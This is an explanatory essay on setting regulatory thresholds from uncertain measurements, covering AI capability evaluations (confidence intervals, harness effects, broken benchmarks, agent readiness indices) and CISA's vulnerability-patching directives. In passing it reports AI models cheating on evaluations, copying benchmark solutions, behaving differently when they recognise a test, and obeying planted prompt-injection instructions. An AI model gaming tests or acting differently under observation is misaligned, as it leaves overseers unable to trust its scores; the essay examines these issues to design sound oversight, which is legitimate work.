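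Reviewers had the same kind of disagreement in an audit of another coding test, SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how it then checked the test's 731 public tasks. An automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks for two groups to review. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the test, while experienced engineers found 249, or 34.1 percent. The two groups' judgements about the type of fault overlapped in 74 percent of cases. Both groups would have advised a regulator against using the test, so their disagreement hardly matters if the result is only advice. But under a rule that disqualified any test with more than 30 percent of its tasks broken, only the engineers' count would disqualify this one.

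Testers also need to test the same version of a model. AISI later ran "The Last Ones" on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Both versions had the same product name, so a rule should identify the exact version that a result covers.

### How large is the error?

Three successes in ten attempts do not establish that a model's true success rate is 30 percent. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of rates that fit such a result. If p is the observed share of successes and n the number of attempts, its limits are

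- (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Over many repetitions, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 percent of the time. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 11 to 60 percent. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails badly with small samples. After 0 successes in 10 it gives an interval of zero width, as if failure were certain forever, while Wilson's limit is 28 percent.

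A rule triggered at 20 percent cannot conclude much from AISI's first result. A model with a true rate of exactly 20 percent would score 3 or more out of 10 about 32 percent of the time. A rule triggered at 50 percent has a similar problem, because a model with a true rate of 50 percent would score 3 or fewer about 17 percent of the time. Whether the duty applies depends on what the rule does with the doubt:

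| The duty applies if | Trigger at 20% | Trigger at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The observed rate is above the trigger | Yes | No |
| The whole interval is above the trigger | No | No |
| Any of the interval is above the trigger | Yes | Yes |

More attempts would narrow the interval enough to settle the result. With 30 successes in 100, the interval runs from 22 to 40 percent, so the model is above 20 percent and below 50 under all three versions of the rule.

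The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of 31 to 83 percent. This overlaps heavily with the earlier version's interval, so the two results alone don't prove that the newer version is better at this attack. AISI has stronger evidence from a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the newer version completed in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had completed before.

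These intervals reflect only chance variation across repeated attempts at one simulation. A thousand attempts would give an almost exact success rate on "The Last Ones" but wouldn't show how the model would do on a different network. The success rate per attempt also isn't always the right measure for the rule. An attacker who can try ten times, with a 30 percent chance of success each time, has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance per attempt is 11 percent, the chance of at least one success is still 69 percent. If the rule is meant to stop models that can carry out such an attack at all, one completed attack is enough to trigger it, however wide the interval is.

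### Guard bands and who bears the doubt

A guard band is a margin for measurement error between the level that a rule's author considers dangerous and the level at which the duty begins. Suppose the author considers a success rate of 50 percent dangerous and is willing to miss a model at that level about 5 percent of the time. With ten attempts, the duty must begin at 3 successes, because a model with a true rate of 50 percent scores 2 or fewer between 5 and 6 percent of the time. This guard band is 20 percentage points wide and causes many false alarms, since a model with a true rate of only 20 percent triggers the duty 32 percent of the time. With 100 attempts, the duty can begin at 42 successes, the guard band shrinks to 8 points, and a model with a true rate of 20 percent will almost never trigger the duty.

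A margin below the dangerous level puts the risk of measurement error on the developer. A margin above it would put that risk on the public, because the duty would begin only when the result is clearly over the line. The choice should depend on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a miss. In the invented example with 100 systems, a miss did far more harm than a false alarm, which is a strong reason to put the risk on the developer. If the duty were very burdensome and the possible harm modest, the margin could belong above the dangerous level.

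Another reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that the developer usually decides how much testing to do, and would have to test more to show that a model is below the threshold. If a regulator had to prove that the model is above it, a developer who ran ten attempts would be less likely to face the obligation than one who ran a hundred.

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a rule of this second kind for licensing AI systems. In safety-critical uses, both a system's score and the lower end of its confidence interval must clear the threshold. The applicant can narrow the interval by supplying more evidence.

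A guard band works only for error of a known size. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ mainly because of how METR counted cheating, and more runs would not remove that difference. A guard band that covered everything from 11 to 270 hours would make the measurement useless as a trigger.

### Does the result depend on the test set-up?

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It describes the situation to the model, passes on the model's answers and controls what the model can remember between steps. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover, are an extreme example of how much a harness can matter. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same OpenAI model on the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

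The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The two scores also used different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, but the gap remains at equal effort:

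| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a duty began at a score of 80 percent, the model would be subject to it at every setting with one harness and at no setting with the other. More effort didn't always raise the score. With the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort, so a rule requiring maximum effort would not necessarily reveal the model's maximum ability.

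Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had objected to the Standard harness. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history, as OpenAI's own products do, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The Standard harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning, so the model had to work out each game again after every move.

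People tend to drop these details when they repeat scores. Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, as if the two were comparable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had itself printed the comparison without saying so. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent.

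ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. For a rule about dangerous ability, the stronger set-up seems the better choice, because customers and attackers will use whatever features the developer offers, and a test without them will miss dangers that appear on the first day of release. The rule has to specify which set-up to use, just as OSHA's standard specifies how to convert noise into a dose.

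### Can the tested party influence the result?

Unlike inspectors measuring a machine's noise, AI evaluators have to consider that the model can affect its own score. GPT-5.6 Sol did so when it cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in an evaluation does not guarantee the same behaviour in use.

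The developer can also influence the measurement in more ordinary ways, by choosing the training data, deciding which version the testers receive and setting conditions on what they publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and says that none of its conclusions changed as a result. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight. Disclosing these limits may be enough when the evaluation is only advisory, but a binding rule needs testers who can publish an unwelcome result without the developer's consent.

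Developers' objections to a test can still be correct. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, and engineers outside the usual benchmark teams could confirm the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading the tests. But OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation later that year, after estimating that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken. A regulator who had followed that advice would have written a faulty test into a rule. It is safer for an independent party to choose the tasks, keep the answers secret and do the scoring, especially since a developer has more reason to influence a score once a duty depends on it.

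### Averages can hide a fatal defect

Many evaluations combine several results into one score. Suppose an email agent scores 0.95 for completing tasks, 0.95 for accuracy, 0.95 for protecting passwords, 0.90 for staying within its permissions and 0.35 for resisting prompt injection. The average is 0.82, which looks respectable. If the agent obeyed every planted instruction and scored 0 on the last test, the average would still be 0.75. Requiring at least 0.5 on each test would block the agent's deployment in both cases.

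A geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, gives more weight to low values, but here it is still 0.77. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes an index that combines a geometric mean with hard blocks, which are single failed conditions that stop deployment whatever the overall score. The index combines scores out of 100 for the agent's behaviour, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance with rules and the organisation's ability to govern it. An agent needs at least 65 for release with caveats, and 85 means it is ready. A hard block, such as a prohibited use, a critical safety failure or missing compliance evidence, limits the index to 64.

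Bousetouane tested the index on 12 configurations, covering three models, each used in healthcare and in finance, with either weak or strong instructions and safeguards. The test used 25 adversarial exchanges to calculate each configuration's index and 10 others to determine whether the configuration passed or failed. Eight failed. The failure had the lower index in 98 percent of all pairings of a failure with a pass, counting a tie as half.

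That is encouraging for the index but is almost no evidence about hard blocks. Six configurations triggered one, but their scores were already between 20 and 57, so the cap at 64 changed none of them. Two others triggered no hard block, scored 70 and 80, earned the label "ready with caveats" and then failed. Both used the weakest model and scored only about 50 for behaviour. All eight failures scored about 52 or less for behaviour and all four passes scored 96 or more, so a minimum on that one score would have sorted every case correctly. The paper's comparison of predictors doesn't match these numbers. In it, the cap brings a small improvement and behaviour alone is the weakest predictor. Twelve cases assembled by the index's inventor are weak evidence for any of this, and none was an agent that an organisation was deciding whether to release.

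Saparning requires a minimum score on each of five dimensions: risk, alignment with intended goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. A system gets a licence only if its lowest score clears the threshold for its country and field of use, though the proposal allows weighted averages for low-risk administrative systems. The definitions still need work. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm but requires a high score on it, so a high score must mean low risk. The proposal has not been tried.

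The two methods catch different defects. A hard block can stop an agent for one catastrophic event in an otherwise excellent record, but only if somebody listed that event beforehand. A minimum catches any kind of poor performance within a dimension, but the dimension's score may itself be an average that hides a fatal defect. Minimums also add false alarms. If a safe system has a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing each of five independent tests, it has a 23 percent chance of failing at least one. A rule with many minimums therefore needs a larger sample for each minimum than a single-score rule needs for its score.

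### Fixing the pass mark before the test

People who choose a pass mark after seeing the results can nearly always find one that gives the answer they want. A team that has spent a year on an agent may think a 21 percent failure rate is good enough and, in good faith, set the standard at "under 25 percent". Extra attempts also make it more likely that an unsafe system will pass. If such a system has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, and its developer may test six versions independently and submit the best, the chance that at least one passes is 47 percent. The rule should therefore fix the test, the pass mark and the number of attempts before anyone sees a result.

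Noyan (2026) set the standard in advance for the study reported in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. Companies often give an AI agent every permission that an employee in the same role might need. Noyan tested a gate that reads each task's description and grants only the permissions the task requires, out of 15 types such as reading a database or sending external email. The study used 600 invented tasks for an imaginary company with six departments, 500 to train the gate and 100 to test it.

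Before the experiments, Noyan committed to a "deployability standard" with two conditions for using the gate to block permissions in a real company. The gate had to leave fewer than 10 percent of tasks without a permission they needed. Its macro-precision, the share of grants that were correct, averaged over permission types, had to be at least 0.90. The first condition protects people trying to get work done, and the second limits what a hijacked agent could misuse.

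Noyan tried two main candidates for the gate, a small language model called RoBERTa-large trained for the purpose and Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Haiku 4.5. Each had six settings for how confident it must be before granting a permission. These are the results at the extremes and at the setting that Noyan recommends:

| Model and setting | Tasks lacking a permission (standard: under 10%) | Macro-precision (standard: 0.90 or more) |
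|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, strictest | 27% | 0.941 |
| RoBERTa-large, recommended | 21% | 0.915 |
| RoBERTa-large, loosest | 16% | 0.832 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 22% | 0.895 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 10% | 0.697 |

No setting of either model met both conditions. Noyan also tried a hybrid that used a fixed list of approved cases for external email, and reported that it fell short too. Its macro-precision was 0.940, but 18 percent of tasks still lacked a permission. The recommended setting failed on 21 of 100 tasks, which is a large enough sample to conclude that it missed the limit, since the whole Wilson interval of 14 to 30 percent lies above that limit.

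Without the commitment, the same data could easily have supported a favourable verdict. The full system removed 84.4 percent of the potential exposure created by giving an agent every permission, with each permission weighted by how dangerous it is. The paper presents that figure prominently and calls the approach potentially deployable, but because of the standard, Noyan could not claim that this version was ready to enforce. The evidence that the commitment came first is Noyan's own account, and a regulator would want a dated copy held by someone else. The standard was also tested only on ordinary work, 600 legitimate tasks, so a gate that passed might still grant dangerous permissions when an attacker had tampered with the task description.

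## Writing the trigger, the duty and the deadline: the case of software patching

Noyan's standard settled in advance what would count as a failure. A binding rule must also specify who has to act on a failure, what they have to do and how soon. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has written three such rules for software patching since 2019, each with a different trigger.

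A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to steal data or take control of a computer. The usual remedy is a patch, a corrected version from the software's maker. Staff must test the patch and often interrupt a service to install it. A large agency has far more unpatched flaws than it can fix at once. A public catalogue gives each known vulnerability a CVE ID (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.

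CISA issues its rules as binding operational directives (BODs). The newest of the three, *BOD 26-04* (2026), cites the federal statute that requires agencies to comply. The directives cover the civilian executive branch, but not national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems.

### CVSS, a score for severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. Most published scores are base scores, which describe the flaw itself and stay the same wherever the software runs. In version 3.1, a rater answers eight multiple-choice questions. Four are about how easy the attack is: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something such as open a file. Three are about the loss of confidentiality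 (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The last is whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. If it can't, and there is some loss, the formula is

- Exploitability = 8.22 × network access × complexity × account × victim's help
- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))
- Base score = exploitability + impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

Each answer has a fixed value. For example, C, I and A are each 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw easily over the internet, with no account and no help from a victim. Exploitability is then 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. If the attack also gives complete control, impact is 5.87 and the score is 9.8. Scores of 9.0 or above are "critical", 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and 4.0 to 6.9 "medium".

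The values come from expert judgement, and nothing in the formula is a probability or a cost. A CVSS score therefore cannot supply the probability p in p × L > C, the test for whether acting is worthwhile. FIRST warns users that CVSS measures severity, not risk. FIRST also offers further questions about whether attack code exists and how much an organisation depends on the system, but many organisations use only the base score.

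Raters also disagree. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 196 CVSS users, found that they scored common types of flaw inconsistently. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68 percent gave different severity ratings to the same vulnerabilities. If a rater calls the attack in the example complex instead of simple, that one answer lowers the score from 9.8 to 8.1 and the rating from "critical" to "high". Someone using the score as advice can ignore the difference, but under CISA's 2019 order it doubled the time allowed for a fix.

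The score is also a poor guide to what attackers do. CISA's 2021 directive, *BOD 22-01*, explains that the base score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, and that attackers have used fewer than 4 percent of known vulnerabilities. They also chain modest flaws, using one to get in and another to gain more control. In November 2026, CISA listed ten newly exploited flaws, one of which had a CVSS score of only 5.3 and let attackers upload files of their choice to a business communications system (The Hacker News, 2026).

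### EPSS, a forecast, and SSVC, a decision tree

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. A statistical model trained on past attacks updates the estimate daily. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) reports that Thorsten Rosendahl, of the security research group Cisco Talos, wants organisations to consider EPSS when deciding how quickly to patch. The EPSS estimate is much closer to the p in the formula, although it covers attacks anywhere in the world rather than on one agency's server.

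EPSS would be an awkward trigger for a duty, though. If a rule required a patch whenever the forecast exceeded 10 percent, the duty could begin on Monday and lapse on Wednesday. The drafter would have to choose a day for reading the forecast, or have the duty continue once it began. A new version of the model could also move thousands of vulnerabilities across the threshold overnight, even if neither the software nor attackers' behavior had changed. None of CISA's three orders uses EPSS as a trigger.

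Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from Carnegie Mellon University's security centre CERT/CC, replaces the score with a series of questions that lead to an action. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes two of the centre's own decision trees. Staff use one to decide whether to decline a vulnerability report, keep track of it or coordinate a response, and the other to decide whether to publish it. *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (Netzer, 2026) sets out a version for agencies. Its questions are whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how important the system is to the agency's work. The answers lead to "Track", "Attend" or "Act".

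People can disagree about these answers too, but unlike a CVSS score of 8.1, an SSVC tree shows which answer is in dispute and what a different answer would change. To become a threshold rule, the tree needs only a deadline and someone to enforce it.

### BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01

CISA issued BOD 19-02 in April 2019. The trigger was a critical or high CVSS rating for a vulnerability on an internet-facing system, and the duty was to fix it. Agencies had 15 days to fix a critical vulnerability and 30 days to fix a high one, counted from the day CISA's scanners first detected it. An agency that missed the deadline had three working days to complete a plan explaining the delay and giving an expected date for the fix. Because CISA did the scanning, an agency could not gain time by failing to look for vulnerabilities. The trigger was flawed because it did not depend on whether attackers were exploiting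 a vulnerability. Agencies had to rush to fix severe vulnerabilities that nobody was exploiting, but had no duty under the directive to fix medium ones that attackers were using every day.

BOD 22-01, of November 2021, dealt with this by replacing the score with a list. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a vulnerability goes on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue if it has a CVE ID, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a vendor update. Because of the last condition, agencies do not have to fix vulnerabilities that have no known remedy. ITPro's *CISA gives civilian agencies two weeks to patch recent security exploits* reports that the catalogue began with 291 vulnerabilities. Agencies had two weeks to fix the newer ones and six months to fix those with a CVE ID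 from before 2021. The order covered both internal and internet-facing systems, and BOD 19-02 remained in force alongside it.

The list made the trigger simple for agencies, because a vulnerability was either on it or not. It also moved the difficult judgement to CISA, whose staff had to decide what counted as reliable evidence and sometimes set shorter deadlines. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Tod Beardsley, who once ran the catalogue for CISA, saying "it was always a little mysterious" when an entry had an unusual deadline of one day or seven. Any list that triggers a duty is likely to be treated as a simple compliance checklist. In *KEVology*, a later study of the catalogue, Beardsley complains that people often treat the catalogue this way, although that was never its purpose.

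A list of past attacks cannot protect the first victims, and it can also be slow. Garrity claims in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that his company, VulnCheck, often has evidence of exploitation days, months or years before CISA lists a flaw. VulnCheck sells a competing list, so the claim needs independent checking. Still, some delay is unavoidable when officials must first verify an attack.

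### BOD 26-04: four questions and sixteen answers

On 10 June 2026 CISA revoked both orders and replaced them with BOD 26-04. It gave as one reason that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and an attack. The new order keeps the KEV catalogue but makes it one of four conditions:

- **Exposed.** People outside the agency can reach the system over a public network such as the internet, without logging in.
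- **Listed.** The vulnerability is in the KEV catalogue.
- **Automatable.** Attackers can reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it.
- **Total control.** The attack gives complete control of the software or discloses all the information on the system. Anything less is partial control.

Two answers to each of four questions make sixteen combinations, and CISA's table assigns a deadline to each. CERT/CC published the table in a form that software can read, in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. Rearranged, it looks like this:

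| Exposed | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline if not listed | Deadline if listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
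| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the system. The whole table reduces to four steps, taken in order:

1. If at least three of the conditions hold, the agency has 3 days.
2. Otherwise, if the vulnerability is listed, or the system is exposed and one other condition holds, it has 14 days.
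3. Otherwise, if the system is exposed or the attack is automatable, it has 60 days.
4. Otherwise, it can wait for the next upgrade.

News reports and vendors' guides gave conflicting accounts of the first step. Netzer wrote that vulnerabilities meeting all four conditions must be fixed within three days, and CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* used the same case as its example. Federal News Network wrote that "at least three" conditions must be met. The table shows that any three are enough, and AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* quotes Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, describing the rule the same way. An agency that waited for all four conditions would give itself 14 or even 60 days to fix flaws that it had to fix in three days.

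Two guides also misstate the table. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) states that any listed vulnerability giving total control has a three-day deadline, but the deadline is 14 days if the system is not exposed and the attack is not automatable. Netzer's copy of the table has the right deadlines but marks four unlisted combinations as listed, so the same answers appear twice with different results. Both companies sell software for managing vulnerabilities. If specialists can misread sixteen rows within days of publication, a rule's author should publish the logic in a form that agencies can load into their software, as CERT/CC did.

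The check for intruders, which CISA calls forensic triage, applies when a listed vulnerability gives an attacker total control and is also exposed or automatable. It is needed because a patch does not remove an attacker who is already inside. The check must be done within three days, and CISA recommends, but does not require, an hourly schedule for doing it. According to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington, the schedule starts when CISA lists the vulnerability. Staff should work out what is affected within 2 hours, collect evidence and then patch within 24, begin analysing the evidence within 48, and report within 72. They should collect evidence before patching because shutting down a computer destroys evidence held in its memory.

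A patching deadline changes when the facts about the system or the flaw change. An agency that disconnects a system from the internet may gain weeks to patch it, because the system is no longer exposed. The deadline can shrink to three days if CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue. As with the airbag and the baby seat, an agency can comply by changing whichever condition is easiest to change.

The four conditions do not count equally. Being on the list guarantees a deadline of 14 days or less, while total control by itself brings no fixed deadline. A critical flaw on an internal server can therefore stay unpatched for years if nobody has exploited it and attackers cannot automate the attack. According to Help Net Security, CISA defends this choice by arguing that attackers inside a network mostly rely on weak configurations and valid passwords, which patches do little to stop. Securin, another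 security vendor, objects that the table rates each vulnerability separately while attackers combine them. An internal flaw with a relaxed deadline could be the second step of an attack that begins on an exposed server. CISA made much the same criticism of CVSS in 2021, and BOD 26-04 does not remove the problem.

### Two invented vulnerabilities under the three orders

Suppose vulnerability A is in an internet-facing file-sharing server. It lets anyone take complete control of the server without an account, and attackers could automate the attack, but nobody is known to have tried. Its CVSS score is 9.8. Vulnerability B is in a public web server. It is just as easy to exploit and automate, but it reveals only a few records and lets nobody change anything, so its score is 5.3. Attackers are already using it, and CISA has listed it. Both vulnerabilities have recent CVE IDs.

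| Order | A: severe, no known attacks | B: modest, attackers are using it |
|---|---|---|
| BOD 19-02 | 15 days | No deadline |
| BOD 22-01 | No deadline | 2 weeks |
| BOD 26-04 | 3 days | 3 days |
| BOD 26-04, if the server were internal | 60 days | 14 days |

BOD 19-02 did not cover flaw B because it was based only on severity, and BOD 22-01 did not cover flaw A because it was based only on past attacks. Under BOD 26-04, each flaw meets three of the four conditions. In practice, though, both older orders applied from 2021 to 2026, and an agency had about two weeks to fix either flaw. For flaws like these, BOD 26-04 therefore mainly shortens the deadline.

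It relaxes other deadlines. BOD 19-02 set a 30-day deadline for exposed flaws with a "high" score. The deadline is now 60 days if such a flaw gives attackers only partial control, they cannot automate its use, and it is not on the list.

### Can agencies patch in three days?

CISA tested the new categories on the vulnerabilities at one large, unnamed civilian agency. About 1 percent would have required a fix within three days, and more than 60 percent could have waited for the next upgrade. Butera hoped the order would save agencies enough time on low-risk flaws to fix the urgent ones faster.

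The size of that saving is uncertain. A vulnerability that can wait for the next upgrade is by definition neither exposed nor listed, and the two earlier orders set no deadline for such flaws, so deferring them frees up staff only at agencies whose own policies had required quicker fixes. At one percent, an agency with 200,000 unpatched flaws would still have 2,000 in the three-day class. Data from a single agency is also weak evidence for a rule covering more than a hundred.

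In a blog post that CyberScoop quotes, CISA's Butera and Jonathan Spring cited figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. Organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days, about 14 times the new deadline. But these figures cover organisations in general, most of which had no legal duty to follow the catalogue, so they are weak evidence of how well the previous order worked on the agencies it bound.

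Beardsley told his LinkedIn followers that he remained "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could patch in three days, and he expected such deadlines to be frequent. In Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, lawyers at the firm Wiley call the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and add that the guidance does not address vulnerabilities that have no patch. This is largely not a problem for vulnerabilities in the catalogue, because CISA lists a flaw only when there is a clear remedy. But an unlisted flaw, such as A, can now have a three-day deadline too, even if the software's maker has not released a patch. In that case, the agency might have to take the server off the internet.

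Butera replied that CISA had discussed the timelines with a few agencies beforehand and had chosen three days over 24 hours because agencies could manage three days. He also pointed to the 180 days agencies had to prepare and offered CISA's help with the checks for intruders. AFCEA notes that these agencies had recently gone through severe budget and staff cuts.

CISA required agencies to meet the new timelines from 7 December 2026, but it was already setting very short deadlines before then. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported on Tuesday 27 October that agencies had until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws, although the number of successful attacks was unclear. An agency can drop other work for one well-publicised emergency,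 but a standing three-day duty is harder to meet because it still applies in a week with ten such flaws. CISA added ten to its catalogue on a single day in late November.

### Checking the agencies' answers

CISA publishes the answers to three of the four questions, but each agency determines whether its own systems are exposed. For vulnerability A, the deadline is three days if the agency answers "yes" and 60 days if it answers "no", so an overworked agency has a reason to overlook an exposed server. An honest agency may also miss one because it doesn't know about every server it owns.

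The directive therefore requires evidence. Agencies must identify and tag every system that outsiders can reach. They must also let CISA scan them from outside and, according to CISA's (2026) announcement of the order, confirm their exposed addresses and domain names every quarter. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) reports that many agencies had been blocking the addresses from which CISA scans, and that CISA told them to stop immediately. Agencies whose systems do not report automatically to CISA's central dashboard must submit machine-readable exposure data every seven days. An agency with a three-day deadline could still expose a server, miss the deadline and disconnect the server before its next report.

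### How the duty reaches cloud providers

BOD 26-04 binds agencies, but much of their software runs on computers owned by private contractors. According to Inside Government Contracts, the order does not apply directly to a contractor unless its contract says so. CISA told agencies to review their contracts and work out what changes to make. A contractor's duty then comes from its contract, much as the 1969 noise limit applied to firms that wanted federal business.

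Cloud services have a quicker route, because agencies generally buy them through a federal certification programme called FedRAMP. Six days after CISA's order, FedRAMP (2026) gave notice that its own rules on detecting, evaluating and fixing vulnerabilities would become mandatory on 7 December 2026. It had planned to do this in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Under the notice, a provider that is not ready can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 if it follows a corrective action plan, which all agencies will hear about. After that date FedRAMP will revoke the certification. The monthly scans that most certified providers used would no longer be sufficient, because a provider that scans once a month can take four weeks to notice a flaw that it should have fixed in three days.

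A provider that loses certification could lose all its federal business, which may well be a stronger sanction than any CISA can impose on a fellow agency. FedRAMP's rules require providers to follow CISA's timelines for listed vulnerabilities unless they have valid technical reasons not to. Providers may also reduce the danger without a full fix, for example by making the flaw unreachable from the internet.

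CISA wrote the order's schedule for federal agencies, but it also encourages private companies to follow the order voluntarily. Wiley's lawyers worry that people will wrongly expect every organisation to meet the schedule.

### When the data are missing

According to CISA's directive, the agency publishes its three answers for every CVE ID. Garrity reports that the published data covered only 45.8 percent of vulnerabilities when the directive came out, which left agencies to assess automation and control themselves for the rest. VulnCheck sells data to fill that gap, so it benefits if the gap looks large. Wiley's lawyers, who have no such product, also expect the information to be incomplete or hard to verify.

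The choice of default can matter more than the choice of deadline. Take an exposed, unlisted vulnerability for which both answers are missing. An agency that assumes the attack is not automatable and gives only partial control has 60 days. One that assumes the worst has three. Even when only the answer on automation is missing, the assumption changes the deadline in six of the eight possible cases:

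| What the agency knows | If it assumes "not automatable" | If it assumes "automatable" |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, listed, total control | 3 days and a check | 3 days and a check |
| Exposed, listed, partial control | 14 days | 3 days |
| Exposed, unlisted, total control | 14 days | 3 days |
| Exposed, unlisted, partial control | 60 days | 14 days |
| Internal, listed, total control | 14 days | 3 days and a check |
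| Internal, listed, partial control | 14 days | 14 days |
| Internal, unlisted, total or partial control | Next upgrade | 60 days |

FedRAMP requires a provider to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence that they cannot. FedRAMP notes that this exceeds CISA's requirement, which is only to evaluate whether they can. The strict default gives the provider, which knows its own software better than FedRAMP does, a reason to investigate, because it gets more time to patch only if it finds such evidence. If the default were lenient, a provider could gain time by not investigating.

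A strict default causes the most problems where data are scarce. With answers missing for half of all vulnerabilities, many harmless flaws would get short deadlines, leaving staff less time for the dangerous ones. FedRAMP limits these problems by applying the default to one question and accepting evidence to the contrary. A strict default is harder to justify when the party under the duty has no practical way to get the missing answer.

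### The parts of a complete rule

The deadlines in BOD 26-04 could not work without several other provisions in the order, though most arguments about it concern how long the deadlines are. The table below compares these provisions with an invented rule on prompt injection for an AI agent that reads and answers a company's email.

| Part of the rule | BOD 26-04 | Invented rule for an email agent |
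|---|---|---|
| Who measures | CISA answers three questions and the agency answers one | A tester whom the regulator appoints |
| What fires the duty | A stated combination of four answers | The agent obeys at least 1 of 200 planted instructions |
| Who must act | The agency that runs the system | The company that runs the agent |
| What they must do | Fix the flaw and, in some cases, check for intruders | Stop the agent from sending email outside the company |
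| By when | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next upgrade | 24 hours after the tester reports the result |
| With what proof | Outside scans, regular exposure data and quarterly confirmation | Records of the agent's permissions, and a new test before it may send email again |
| If data are missing | The agency makes its own assessment; FedRAMP tells providers to assume automation | A version without a test result counts as having failed |

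The invented rule requires the company, not the developer of the underlying model, to act because the company controls the agent's permissions. The company can carry out this duty within a day, even if nobody yet knows how to make the agent resist planted instructions. The trigger is strict, but an agent with no failures in 200 attempts could still have a true failure rate of almost 2 percent.

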